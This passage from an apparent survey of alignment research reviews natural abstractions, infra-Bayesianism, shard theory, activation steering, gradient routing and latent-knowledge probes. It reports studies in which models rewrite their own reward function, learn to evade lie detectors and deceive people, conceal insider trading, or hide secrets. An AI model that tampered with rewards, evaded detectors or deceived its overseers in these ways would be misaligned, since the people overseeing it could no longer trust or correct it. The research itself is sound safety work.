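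Wentworth answered that the local structure of physics strongly favours some variables over others. For instance, it makes no sense to mix the states of five patches of space that are far apart, and how one describes each patch internally doesn't affect the result. A physicist commented that quantum mechanics researchers have a similar problem and also use locality to choose their variables. One of the three critics was still doubtful, because describing a large number of particles by their centre of mass seems reasonable and involves all of them at once. Many overlapping local changes can also add up to a nonlocal one. Locality therefore rules out the strangest choices of variables, but it did not yet determine the right ones.

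The third gap was that the theorems describe infinite limits. A gear's speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise erases any information about it before it reaches another galaxy, and by the heat death of the universe nothing will depend on it. The abstractions people care about exist at intermediate distances, where the telephone theorem gives no definite result. Wentworth agreed with this too. He defended his informal proofs by saying that he had not known how to handle the finite case and that rigour is wasted on the wrong version of a theorem. The critic replied that most of the work would probably be in the finite case, and Wentworth admitted that that case had been harder than he expected when he wrote most of the posts.

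### Missing experiments

Wentworth regarded the natural abstraction hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim, and had developed the theory so that he could test it. In April, September and December 2021, he seemed optimistic about running experiments soon. Almost two years after he announced the project, Jenner and colleagues could find no major published test.

He had run some smaller experiments without writing them up. He and a collaborator, Jeffery Andrade, tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulation of cells on a grid, but this basically failed. An attempt to find "local" abstractions in an image-generating network worked quite well. He had also done some simple checks on networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits.

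The critics sketched an experiment of their own on MNIST, which *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions* describes in four steps:

1. Train a model that assigns a probability to every possible image of a digit.
2. Search for the smallest variable that makes the pixels independent of one another once its value is known.
3. Check whether this variable corresponds to something people recognise, ideally which digit it is and the style of the handwriting.
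4. Separately, redraw an image pixel by pixel many times, and see whether the digit and the style survive.

If both procedures kept the digit and the style and discarded the rest, that would be good evidence that the definitions capture human concepts. The critics warned that the calculations might be intractable and that the variable might store the right information in an unreadable form. Wentworth liked the idea, but replied that he ran experiments to find the right answer quickly, not to produce a proof he could defend to other people. That is a reasonable way to run one's own research, but it gives outsiders little evidence for judging the work, so the reply did not resolve the objection.

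Other researchers had tested whether networks converge, with mixed results. Jenner and colleagues cited evidence that image networks often develop similar circuits, but also three studies that count against strong versions of universality. Li and colleagues found in 2014 that some features appear in one network and not in another. McCoy, Min and Linzen showed in 2019 that separate training runs of the language model BERT generalise differently. In 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda found that networks trained on a group theory task learned different representations, in different orders, even when the architecture and data order were the same.

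### Would a theory of abstraction help with safety?

The critics identified four ways the agenda could make AI safer. Researchers could learn whether AI systems share human concepts, say what human values are about, find better definitions of terms such as "agency", and work out what to look for inside a network. The critics considered all four plausible and were glad that somebody was working on them, but they doubted that some of them required the theory. For example, probability theory formally rests on measure theory, but people do much useful probability without it. Wentworth replied that he did not expect the need for a theory of abstraction to be obvious to anyone who had not repeatedly tried and failed to do without one, which explains his confidence but does not give sceptics a reason to agree.

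They also disagreed about interpretability. Wentworth thought most researchers in the field lacked a theory of which structures in the world a network's components might represent. Jenner and colleagues answered that researchers usually understand a network's inputs, so they can test ideas about what a component means if they can work out how the network transforms those inputs. Wentworth objected that a network is already a fully specified circuit with known inputs, so if knowing both were enough, there would be no interpretability problem. The existing successes, such as edge detectors in image networks, involve very small circuits. One of the critics agreed entirely that the approach fails on larger circuits, but was unsure how Wentworth meant to use his theory instead. Wentworth's reply was at least as strong as the objection.

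### Soares on finite windows

In 2022 Soares named natural abstractions as one of the few agendas that addressed the hard part of alignment. He also studied Wentworth's technical results that year, partly by questioning Wentworth throughout a delayed journey of about 36 hours, and was less impressed by them. He published his review in 2023.

Soares shared the hope behind the agenda. Even a superintelligence needs the concept of energy, or something equivalent, to predict how a gas will behave much later, unless it can simulate every collision. He wanted to know how far concepts such as "tree" and "window" are like energy in this way.

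Wentworth offered Soares a theorem about resampling, which implies that far-apart parts of a system share no information beyond what resampling conserves. Soares tried to test it on small cases and discovered that it applies only to infinitely many variables. He also found a case in which the mutual information in the infinite system was not the limit of its values in larger and larger finite systems. He concluded that he could learn nothing about windows from the theorem, because there are only finitely many of them.

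He did not publish his example, but a row of n coins shows how a result about an infinite system can be badly wrong for every finite version of it. All the coins are fair and independent except the last, which is set so that the number of heads is even. Once the other coins are known, each coin has only one possible value. Redrawing them one at a time therefore changes nothing, and the system keeps all n − 1 bits of information, however large n is. In the infinite limit there is no last coin to enforce the rule, so all the coins are independent and redrawing them preserves no information.

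Soares made a sharper version of the critics' objection about limits. He noted that physicists often use equations that work well in finite cases and break down at infinity, whereas Wentworth's theorem had the opposite problem. He thought somebody could probably fix it, but he had tried a little and given up.

Soares also objected to Wentworth's use of the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem. Wentworth had reasoned that if only a small amount of information travels far, then a short summary of local observations should be enough to estimate it. But the theorem assumes that such a summary exists, which doesn't follow from the amount of information being small. For example, if only the centre of a Cauchy distribution (which looks like a normal distribution with much heavier tails) is unknown, there is a single number to estimate, yet no summary shorter than the full list of measurements keeps everything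 they reveal about it. Soares thought the existence of short summaries was the main thing that needed explaining. Wentworth agreed that this was "a great big gap in the current theorems".

Soares complained more broadly that Wentworth's claims in English went well beyond his mathematics. He suggested, charitably, that Wentworth had some beliefs and, separately, some suggestive results that felt related to them. Wentworth rejected this reading when he saw a draft, so they still disagreed about how much the results supported. The critics' exchange with Wentworth over what was "basically proven" gives Soares's complaint some support.

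Soares's last doubt was about safety. He guessed that a definition loose enough to include windows would admit a huge number of natural abstractions, and that the ones a mind uses would depend on its architecture, training and goals. An AI system could then share many human concepts and still lack the ones that matter for human values. Nobody had a theorem or an experiment that could settle this. He was still enthusiastic about Wentworth's research directions, because he thought good intuitions were harder to acquire than caution about one's own results.

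### Matolcsi on infra-Bayesianism

David Matolcsi criticised infra-Bayesianism in early 2023 and soon afterwards won a prize for explaining it, so he evidently understood the theory. *result of the bounty contest to explain infra bayes* records a prize fund of $1,480 for an explanation in the language of game theory. No entry did exactly that, but Matolcsi received 75% of the money for a non-technical introduction, which the organiser considered the best conceptual explanation so far.

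He examined the mathematics in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023) and set out his general doubts in a separate review that he called "mostly critical". He took seriously the problem of non-realisability, in which none of a learner's hypotheses is true, and thought it plausible that infra-Bayesianism brings researchers closer to solving it, but he concluded that the general guarantees anyone could currently prove were "pretty weak".

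A coin game illustrates how a guarantee can be correct and still be weak. In each round, an agent either bets on heads, which pays 1 if the coin lands heads, or takes a sure 0.3. It sees every flip. The chance of heads is 0.9 in most rounds but only 0.1 in one round out of ten, and the agent cannot predict which. Suppose its only hypothesis is that the chance is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.9 in every round. This is true, so the theory's guarantee applies:

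- The bet is worth 0.1 in the worst case, so the agent takes the sure 0.3 every time.
- No policy has a better worst case under this hypothesis, so the agent's regret is exactly zero.
- An agent that always bet would earn 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 per round on average.

The agent fully meets its guarantee but gives up 0.52 per round. A Bayesian who averaged over the range would value the bet at 0.5 and take it, and would do well in this game because the coin happens to be favourable. In the AXRP interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy explained that she does not average because any average leads back to ordinary Bayesianism and loses the guarantee.

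A better answer is to give the agent more hypotheses. One might be that at most a fifth of the rounds are bad, which guarantees an average of at least 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 for betting. An agent that considers both hypotheses can bet while heads come up often enough, and return to the sure payment if they stop. The same reasoning answers a common worry that an agent which plans for the worst would be paralysed by the possibility of a stroke in the next few seconds. The agent can learn a hypothesis that puts a low upper limit on the chance of a stroke and plan accordingly, because infra-Bayesian agents assume the worst only about things that none of their hypotheses restrict.

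This is a good reply to the charge of excessive pessimism, but the weakness remains. The strength of an agent's guarantee depends on whether its hypotheses capture the useful regularities in its environment. Too few hypotheses may make the guarantee weak, while too many may make learning impossibly slow. A strong theory would identify a class of hypotheses that is rich enough for realistic environments and can still be learned in a reasonable time. Matolcsi therefore questioned how much the theorems establish, but did not dispute that they are correct.

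He also doubted that the theory would describe the AI systems people were likely to build. Kosoy intended infra-Bayesianism as an example of a better way to reason than standard probability theory, one that a very capable agent might use even though it breaks some of the standard rules. Matolcsi thought that powerful systems built with current methods would probably not be optimised enough to follow any such ideal closely. He could easily imagine that the first AI systems capable of ending the world would not be very coherent.

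Kosoy guessed that people could learn useful things about real systems by treating them as approximations to infra-Bayesian agents. Her position is reasonable, since ordinary Bayesianism is also only an ideal, as Matolcsi pointed out. But an approximation is informative only if someone can tell how close it is, and Kosoy's reply gave no way to measure this for a trained network. The link between the theory and real systems remained a hope, much as Larsen had described it the year before.

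Other objections concerned safety, particularly in physicalism. One commenter on Matolcsi's review thought the physicalist theory might work as an account of capable agents if Kosoy did not also try to derive an alignment solution from it. The commenter regarded the monotonicity principle, under which running more programs is never worse, as a sign of a fatal problem. Kosoy already had doubts about the principle, so she and the commenter differed mainly over whether it could be fixed. The commenter also doubted her defence against hypothetical superintelligences that simulate the AI system. If a system has good reason to believe in such a simulator and decides to cooperate with it, people may be unable to intervene. This objection is weaker than the first because PreDCA was supposed to make the system discard such hypotheses before acting on them.

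### The same critics in later reviews

In 2023, Leech listed two critiques of natural abstractions, a "summary and critique" and one by Soares. Matolcsi remained the only listed critic of Kosoy's agenda through 2025. The repeated listing doesn't show that the matter is settled, because repeating a link in an index adds no new assessment.

Jenner and colleagues tried to use Wentworth's mathematics and found that the theorems fail to cover finite systems. Soares separately ran into the same problem, and Wentworth confirmed it. Soares had studied the work before Jenner and colleagues published their critique, but he read theirs before posting his own, so the two critiques were not fully independent. He considered theirs the better one overall. The reviews contain no comparable second check of Matolcsi's conclusions about infra-Bayesianism.

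The short list may also reflect a loss of interest. One of the three critics of natural abstractions later stood by the objections but thought the post had been less useful than hoped, because people were discussing the agenda much less than before. The critic also regretted not making it clearer that Wentworth's writing was "wildly more optimistic" than the critic's own view.

A link in the critiques field also doesn't show how the researcher responded. By the time the first shallow review came out, Wentworth had accepted the objections about encoding and finite systems and was already working on both. Shallow Review's 2025 entry, *Natural abstractions*, lists a later paper by Wentworth and David Lorell on latent variables that stay stable across different ontologies. Because the 2023 critiques predate that paper, they identify the problems it would need to solve but not whether it solves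 them.

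## 2022 to 2026: shard theory and latent-knowledge research become experimental

Critics of natural abstractions and infra-Bayesianism complained that both theories had little connection to trained networks. Shard theory and the study of latent knowledge also began as arguments, but researchers soon tested ideas from both on real models. The experiments gave clear results, though often about easier questions than those the agendas started with.

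### Reward as a shaping force

Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that the usual textbook description of a system trained by reinforcement learning, as trying to get as much reward as possible, confuses the effect of training with the goals of the trained system.

Turner's main example is a person eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers a reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, a process called credit assignment. Those thoughts were probably about the friends, the nearby shop and the slice on the plate, so the person becomes more inclined to go out for pizza with friends. If the person had been thinking about their reward circuitry, credit assignment would have strengthened that thought and made them more interested in reward for its own sake. He accepted that this could happen but saw no reason to expect it by default.

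He called a system a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. Training strengthens the parts of its network that recognise trash and pick it up. The robot may later work out what the button does and realise that it could press the button itself. But doing so would train it to press the button and leave trash on the floor, so if it cares about clearing trash, it has a reason not to.

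One argument against Turner's view is that some learning algorithms provably converge on the behaviour that earns the most reward. Value iteration, for example, estimates how good each situation is and repeatedly updates each estimate using the values of the situations that can follow. Turner pointed out that if such a theorem applied to people, their brains would force them to cross the world for cocaine. But the theorems assume that learning covers every possible situation, and a real robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

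Another argument is that training selects for high reward, so it must produce systems that want reward. Turner replied that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing people who pursue it. Training also selects for anything that reliably accompanies reward. If a system gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then systems that want reward, the goal or red things will all score equally well. ARC's two reporters also score equally well in training. Turner's reply shows that training doesn't have to produce reward optimisers, but it still could.

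Turner argued that reward-seeking was unlikely because an agent's main goals form before it learns that reward exists. A robot, for example, learns about trash long before it learns about reward. Language models, however, have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, and Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed this case. He has since dropped the argument and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did, though he still does not expect it to emerge spontaneously from ordinary training. In 2023 he also limited the essay to methods that adjust behaviour directly, without planning. This excludes the planning agents that readers of Larsen and Lifland's review had raised as a counterexample.

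Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) trained a model on progressively worse ways of gaming its tasks, then gave it a chance to rewrite its own reward function, an extreme form of reward-seeking. The model did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials, which Turner counts as support for his view. But rewriting the function is only one way to pursue reward. A model that does a task to get reward may behave exactly like one that does it for its own sake, and no reliable test distinguishes them.

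### Values as shards

Pope and Turner applied this view of reward to people in September 2022. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from CHAI, the Berkeley centre where Turner was a postdoctoral researcher, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile triggers reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to tell a joke. Over time this produces a "friendship shard", which is active mainly when friends are relevant.

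Shards can start out very simple. *Shard Theory - is it true for humans?* (2024), by the pseudonymous ErisApprentice, retells the example of a baby who enjoys juice. At first, reward strengthens only the baby's tendency to grab a juice pouch in front of it. Later, reward strengthens moving around to find the pouch, and then thinking about where it might be. By this stage the shard can influence plans. Pope and Turner describe the choice between plans as a kind of bidding, in which the juice shard supports plans that lead to juice and other shards may oppose them.

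Pope and Turner inferred that the genome does not specify human values in detail. For example, a brain learns its concept of death, and the neurons that will represent it are not fixed in advance, so the genome cannot wire a fear directly to that concept. They concluded that the genome supplies a learning process and some fairly simple rewards, and that people's values grow from these through experience.

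If that is true of people, it may also be true of AI systems. Developers would only need to find rewards and experiences that produce good shards, not write down a perfect objective. David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022) describes the aim as explaining how reinforcement relates to the values a system learns, in both humans and AI models. A mature theory would let developers predict from a training plan what the resulting system would care about.

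Besides the account of human values, this conclusion requires that AI training resemble human learning in the relevant ways and that developers be able to control which shards determine behaviour when they conflict. When Filan interviewed Pope in 2023, they discussed whether an advanced AI system would remain a mixture of contextual desires or become a single coherent optimiser. If it becomes an optimiser, its initial shards may reveal little about what it finally pursues.

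### Objections and replies

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objected that many human values are heritable. Twin studies find genetic influence even on political attitudes, which seems odd if values come from experience. When a commenter raised the same objection, Turner compared values to mathematical ability, which is probably heritable although no gene encodes algebra. Genes could affect how quickly parts of the brain learn or how their neurons first connect. This explanation reconciles heritability with learned values, but it makes the theory harder to apply. If small differences in the learning process change people's values, the much larger differences between brains and neural networks could matter even more.

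ErisApprentice compared shard theory with research in psychology and neuroscience. The theory's emphasis on context fits conditioning well, but ErisApprentice found that it leaves out top-down influences, which may make learned values less tied to particular situations. For instance, someone who adopts a general principle may apply it in situations where they have never been rewarded for doing so.

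Another objection is that people often cooperate because others of roughly equal power watch and respond to them, and a far more powerful AI system would not face the same pressure. Turner replied that what matters is which thoughts the feedback strengthens, and that developers have complete control over an AI system's rewards. This is a good reply for the training period, but developers can only reward what they notice. Robot grippers have learned to place a hand between the camera and an object so that they seem to be holding it, and if people reward this, they strengthen whatever produced the deception.

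Turner answered that concern by pointing out that, if shard theory is right, similar learning processes are the only ones known to have produced human-compatible values. Anyone who thinks training on human feedback must fail should therefore explain why a similar process works in people. That is a fair challenge, but it has plausible answers. Evolution shaped people's rewards, and people grow up among others who are about as good at detecting deception as they are at deceiving.

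The same problem arose in Turner's sketch for training an AI system to value diamonds. Wentworth objected that Turner had not explained what would stop the system from learning to exploit mistakes in how people gave rewards. Soares doubted that a diamond shard would survive unchanged once the system became much more capable and reflected on its conflicting drives. Shard theorists reply that a shard able to influence plans will steer the system away from plans that would weaken it. But this protects whatever shard has formed, and that shard might value things that look like diamonds to the person giving rewards.

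Lawrence Chan and Leon Lang, who had also criticised natural abstractions, each separated shard theory into individual claims. Chan's nine theses range from the modest claim that shards are a good model of agents to the claim that developers can reliably shape an agent's final values through its rewards. Separating the claims was useful because evidence for the modest ones does little to support the ambitious ones. One reader thought that most of the true claims had already appeared in other research under different names. Pope and Turner had not provided the mathematical definition that another reader wanted, one precise enough to predict how many neurons a shard contains and whether those neurons change during training.

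### The maze and the cheese vector

The experiment that came closest to testing the theory used a small network that steers a mouse through mazes. Langosco and colleagues had trained the network by rewarding it when the mouse reached a piece of cheese, which was always in a five-by-five region in the top-right corner. As in Turner's example of the red object, going to the cheese and going to the corner earned almost the same reward.

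Mini, Grietzer, Sharma and colleagues (2023), including Turner, studied the network in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. It was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was closer to the point where the two routes split. Straight-line distance from that point mattered even after they accounted for path length, which would be strange if the network were simply planning the shortest route to a goal.

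They then looked for how the network represents the cheese. They ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, recorded the activity at one layer each time, and subtracted the activity without cheese from the activity with it. The difference is the "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector while the network ran made the mouse behave roughly as though the cheese were not there. Adding it had little effect. They also found eleven channels that tracked the position of the cheese, and could sometimes draw the mouse to a different place by changing a single value in one channel.

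The team concluded that the network pursued several goals depending on context, as shard theory predicts, but shard theory is not the only theory that predicts this. Langosco and colleagues had designed the training to be ambiguous because they expected networks to learn the wrong goal from it, and a mixture of two goals that always coincided during training is not very surprising. The study also examined mainly one network, so it could not show how changing the rewards would affect the goals. It supports the claim that goals can depend on context and shows that people can sometimes locate and alter them. It provides very little evidence about whether developers could choose the values of a more capable system.

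### Steering language models

Turner's group soon tried the same arithmetic on language models. In *Activation Addition* (2023), Turner, Thiergart, Gavin Leech (who began the shallow reviews) and colleagues ran GPT-2-XL on the words "Love" and "Hate" and subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love". They multiplied the difference by five and added it at an early layer while the model continued the prompt "I hate you because". The model then tended to produce affectionate text. A similar vector for weddings made the model better at predicting text on that subject without making it much worse at predicting other text.

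Rimsky, Gabrieli, Schulz and colleagues (2023), again including Turner, made the vectors more reliable in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They averaged the difference in activations over hundreds of pairs of answers to multiple-choice questions, with one answer in each pair showing a behaviour and the other not. They tested seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and willingness to accept correction. Adding or subtracting the vectors changed how often the model showed most of these behaviours, even after fine-tuning or with instructions in the prompt. It reduced the model's general knowledge only slightly.

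The method grew out of the maze experiment, but it does not test shard theory. A direction that makes a model talk about weddings need not represent one of the model's values, and other theories of neural networks also predict that such directions exist. The method's practical usefulness is uncertain. Tan and colleagues showed in 2024 that the same vector could have the intended effect on some inputs and the opposite effect on others. At Google DeepMind, Turner and colleagues used trained steering vectors to make early versions of Gemini 1.5 more truthful. After the model was updated, ordinary prompts worked at least as well, and *Steering Gemini Using BIDPO Vectors* (2025) reports that the project ended for this reason.

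### Gradient routing

Steering changes a model after training, while gradient routing controls which part of the network learns from which data during training. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler, Wybitul and colleagues, 2024), which Turner again co-authored, introduced the method. Normally, every training example can adjust every weight. With gradient routing, developers choose a region of the network and block the adjustments that certain examples would make outside it.

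In the simplest experiment, a network compressed images of handwritten digits into a short list of numbers and then reconstructed the images from it. The team let the digits 0 to 4 train one half of the list and 5 to 9 the other. After training, the second half contained enough information to reconstruct the digits 5 to 9 but not 0 to 4. In language models, the team directed learning about a topic such as virology to a chosen region and then deleted that region. This made the models worse at the topic but left most of their other abilities intact. The method worked even when the team had labelled only some of the relevant text.

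Another experiment, more relevant to values, used an agent in a small grid world that could reach either of two targets. Its overseers could only sometimes see which one it had reached, and the team used these labelled cases to train separate parts of the network for the two targets. They then kept only the part that led to the desired one. When oversight was rare, this worked better than training on the labelled cases alone.

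Someone who believed shard theory might build gradient routing to decide in advance where each shard would form. But the experiments would have worked equally well if the theory were false, because the team imposed the separation rather than finding it in an ordinary network. Researchers at Anthropic have since developed the method further. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov and colleagues (2025) removed knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring that knowledge by further training took seven times as many steps as it did with an earlier method of making models forget. This is a good result for controlling dangerous knowledge, but it has little to do with how values form.

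### What became of the name

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* describes "(Descendents of) shard theory" as "Now more of an empirical ML agenda". Only one of the entry's three listed outputs, gradient routing, is an experiment. The others are Turner's essay on whether AI systems might seek power for its own sake and ErisApprentice's comparison of the theory with psychology. The steering work has a separate entry, which names Turner among others. The description is accurate for the people involved but less so for the theory, because nobody had turned it into a continuing series of experiments.

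The 2025 edition has no entry for shard theory. Arb Research mentions it only as a related topic under "Character training and persona steering", which covers ways to shape a language model's personality. Gradient routing appears under unlearning. The closest match to the original idea is an entry on human inductive biases. Its theory of change is that people learn trust and honesty, so AI systems might learn them in a similar way. None of the researchers named in that entry belonged to Team Shard.

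Turner has continued to study how training shapes AI systems. Arb Research lists him under inoculation prompting, in which developers ask a model for mild misbehaviour during training so that it doesn't learn to misbehave more generally. This fits the idea that the effect of reinforcement depends on context. In 2025 he suggested that models might become misaligned partly by being trained on stories about misaligned AI. Tice and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of such text. Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems reduced the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. The experiment links training data to later behaviour, as shard theorists had hoped to do, but it does not rely on the concept of shards.

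### A probe without labels

Research on latent knowledge became experimental in December 2022, when Burns, Ye, Klein and colleagues published *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. ARC had worried that a reporter trained on human answers would learn to copy human mistakes. Burns and colleagues looked for a feature inside a language model that behaved like truth without using human answers, relying instead on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

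Their method, contrast-consistent search, works as follows:

1. Take a yes-or-no question and write it out twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no".
2. Run the model on both versions and record its internal activity. Adjust the two sets of recordings so that a probe cannot simply detect which word came last.
3. Train a small probe to give each version a probability of being true, p₊ for "yes" and p₋ for "no", while minimising

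(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1, and the second is small when one of them is close to 0. If the probe gives 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. A probe that gives 0.5 to both is consistent but uninformative, and its loss is 0.25. The method cannot determine which of the two answers is "true", so researchers need a little extra information to decide.

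Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was correct about 71% of the time, compared with 67% for the models' own answers. It was also less sensitive to the wording of the questions. When Burns and colleagues used a prompt that encouraged one model to give wrong answers, the model's accuracy fell by up to 9.5 percentage points, but the probe's did not. This was early evidence that a model can contain correct information that its output does not reflect.

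But a probe that predicts human beliefs rather than the truth would also have a low loss, because people who believe a statement usually disbelieve its negation. This is the problem of ARC's human simulator, and removing the human labels does not solve it.

Farquhar, Varma, Kenton and colleagues (2023) proved more generally in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any property that divides questions into two groups, such as having an odd or even number of letters. The probe could give "yes" a probability of 1 and "no" a probability of 0 for every odd question, and do the reverse for every even one, without using any information about the correct answers. Whether training finds truth therefore depends on which properties are easiest to read from the model's activity.

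They also showed that this happens in practice. When they added "banana" or "shed" at random to the end of film reviews, the probes often sorted the reviews by that word instead of by whether they were positive. When the prompt in another experiment included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes often found her opinion instead of the right answer. Laurito and colleagues later reduced the first problem with *Cluster-Norm* (2024), which groups similar inputs and adjusts each group separately. They acknowledged that the method does not separate what a model knows from what it thinks someone else believes.

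### Quirky models

A better test needs a model that gives wrong answers for a known reason. Mallen, Brumley, Kharchenko and colleagues (2023) built such models for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They fine-tuned language models to answer twelve sets of questions correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In one arithmetic task, when the prompt contained "Bob", the model treated a sum as correct if its first digit was one too high.

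The team trained probes on easy questions with Alice in the prompt and tested them on harder questions with Bob. This replicates an important part of ARC's problem, in which people can check the easy cases but must trust the reporter on the rest. The probes usually gave the right answer even when the model did not, especially when trained on the middle layers.

The team scored the probes by how often they ranked a random true statement above a random false one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap between the truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those in its training set. If the model scored 1 with Alice and 0.5 with Bob, for example, a probe that recovered 89% of the gap would score about 0.95 with Bob. Unlike the probe from Burns and colleagues, this one used correct labels, so its success suggests that training on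 reliable easy cases can work, at least when the errors are this artificial.

The models may have made the task easier than it would be in practice. They could already produce the correct answers before fine-tuning, which then taught them to change their output when one name appeared. A network could do this by keeping the original computation and altering the result near the end, and the strong results in the middle layers are consistent with that. A model that had learned to mislead people throughout its training might not store the truth in a form that is so easy to extract.

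The design also cannot distinguish truth from Alice's opinion, because Alice is always right. A probe that predicts what Alice would say passes every test, even when Bob is in the prompt. ARC's hard case requires questions that Alice also gets wrong.

Mallen and colleagues also tried to flag Bob's answers by looking for unusual internal activity, and scored 0.95 on the same scale. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) later tested many more detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. Some did very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks.

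### Models with secrets

For *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a piece of information but deny knowing it when asked. Models in one family played a word game in which they gave hints about a secret word without revealing it. Models in another wrote replies that fitted the user's gender but claimed not to know it.

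The team used another language model as an auditor and measured how often each method helped it guess the secret. Some methods used only text from the model that had the secret, while others used its internal activity. The logit lens, for example, shows which word a model would produce if it stopped at an intermediate layer. Many methods beat simple baselines. One of the most effective was to write the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret word is", and let the model finish the sentence.

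This is useful for auditing, but it falls far short of ARC's plan for a reporter that reads a network. A model that reveals its secret after a few words of encouragement has learned to refuse a question but not to hide the information from every method. The auditor also knows roughly what kind of secret to look for, so they can tell when an answer makes sense.

Other researchers have tried to detect deception directly. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe on simple honest and dishonest responses from Llama 3.3 70B, then tested it in more realistic situations, such as a model concealing insider trading. Its AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, it caught 95–99% of deceptive responses, but they still considered it too weak to rely on as a defence. *Liars' Bench*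 (2025), by Kretschmar and colleagues, supports their caution. On its more than 72,000 honest and dishonest responses from four models, existing detectors consistently missed certain kinds of lies, particularly those that can't be identified from the conversation alone.

Larsen warned in 2022 that a model trained against a reporter would drift towards whatever the reporter gets wrong. Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested a version of this with lie detectors in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. With one training method, models learned to evade the detector, as Larsen had feared, and deceived people in more than 85% of cases. They became honest if the detector caught enough lies or if training kept them close to the original model.

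The closest recent work to ARC's original reporter is *Activation Oracles* (2025), by Karvonen, Chua, Dumas and colleagues. They trained language models to take another model's internal activity as input and answer questions about it in plain English. The oracles could reveal information that fine-tuning had added to a model, even though their training included no activity from fine-tuned models. On all four main tests, they matched or beat earlier methods for reading a model's internals. An oracle is a reporter in ARC's terms and has the same weakness, since it could learn to give answers that people find plausible whenever nobody can check them.

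### The missing hard case

Arb Research still gives "Extracting latent knowledge" a worst-case target and names Christiano among the agenda's researchers. The theory of change is close to ARC's, since it aims to supervise models on tasks too difficult for people to check. But the experiments listed mostly concern facts that people already know, such as a model's secret word or the correct sum, because researchers need to know the answer to score the result.

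These facts also involve human concepts. Language models learn from human text, so it is not surprising that simple probes can find their representations of truth, gender or arithmetic. The experiments therefore don't test the case that worried ARC most, in which a model's concepts don't match human ones. The success of simple probes is mild evidence for Wentworth's view that such mismatches are rare, but only for concepts that models could readily learn from people.

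*A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* (2025), the only critique the entry lists, raises a further problem with deception. People describe deception in terms of beliefs and intentions, and nobody knows how these correspond to particular computations in a network. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) made the related point in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that testing a detector requires examples that researchers can confidently label as strategic deception, and they have very few. A model that lies because it was instructed to play a liar may not resemble one that lies to achieve a goal of its own.

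Despite these gaps, the experiments are relevant to ARC's problem. ARC could not tell from theory alone whether its counterexamples would occur in real networks. Work on probes has confirmed one of its concerns, that training can find someone's opinion instead of the truth. It has also shown that a probe trained on easy cases often works on somewhat harder ones, which ARC could not assume.

An experiment with the chess program AlphaZero comes closer to the missing case, though Arb Research classifies it as reverse engineering. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from the program that did not seem to be part of human chess and used them to choose practice positions for four grandmasters. All four became better at finding AlphaZero's moves in positions that used the same concepts. The grandmasters could learn these concepts from examples, and because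 the subject was chess, the researchers could check them independently. In ARC's worst case, people can neither learn what the AI knows from examples nor check it independently.

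## 2023 to 2026: heuristic arguments and the attempt to beat sampling

While other researchers tested probes on language models, ARC kept working on heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity by presuming independence until someone points out a connection. The 2023 shallow review listed ARC's output as "Nothing public". ARC has published regularly since then, and in 2025 it reorganised its work around a goal that outsiders can check. The goal is to find algorithms that predict a network's average behaviour from its weights, at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs would for the same amount of computation.

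### Rare outputs in small language models

ARC's first experimental paper was about failures too rare to show up in testing. If developers can test a model on only 100,000 inputs and see no failures, they can't tell whether the true failure rate is, say, one in a million or one in a trillion. At one in a million, a widely used model would soon fail, and a change in the inputs it receives could make failures much more common.

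Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simple version of this problem. Their models had between one and four layers, according to Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation*. They picked a token (a word or part of a word) that a model almost never ranks first as its next output, and tried to estimate how often random inputs would make it do so. They compared two kinds of method:

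- Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token and then corrects for the search. If the search makes an input 1,000 times as common as it should be, each appearance counts as a thousandth.
- Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to the results and uses it to estimate the rare cases.

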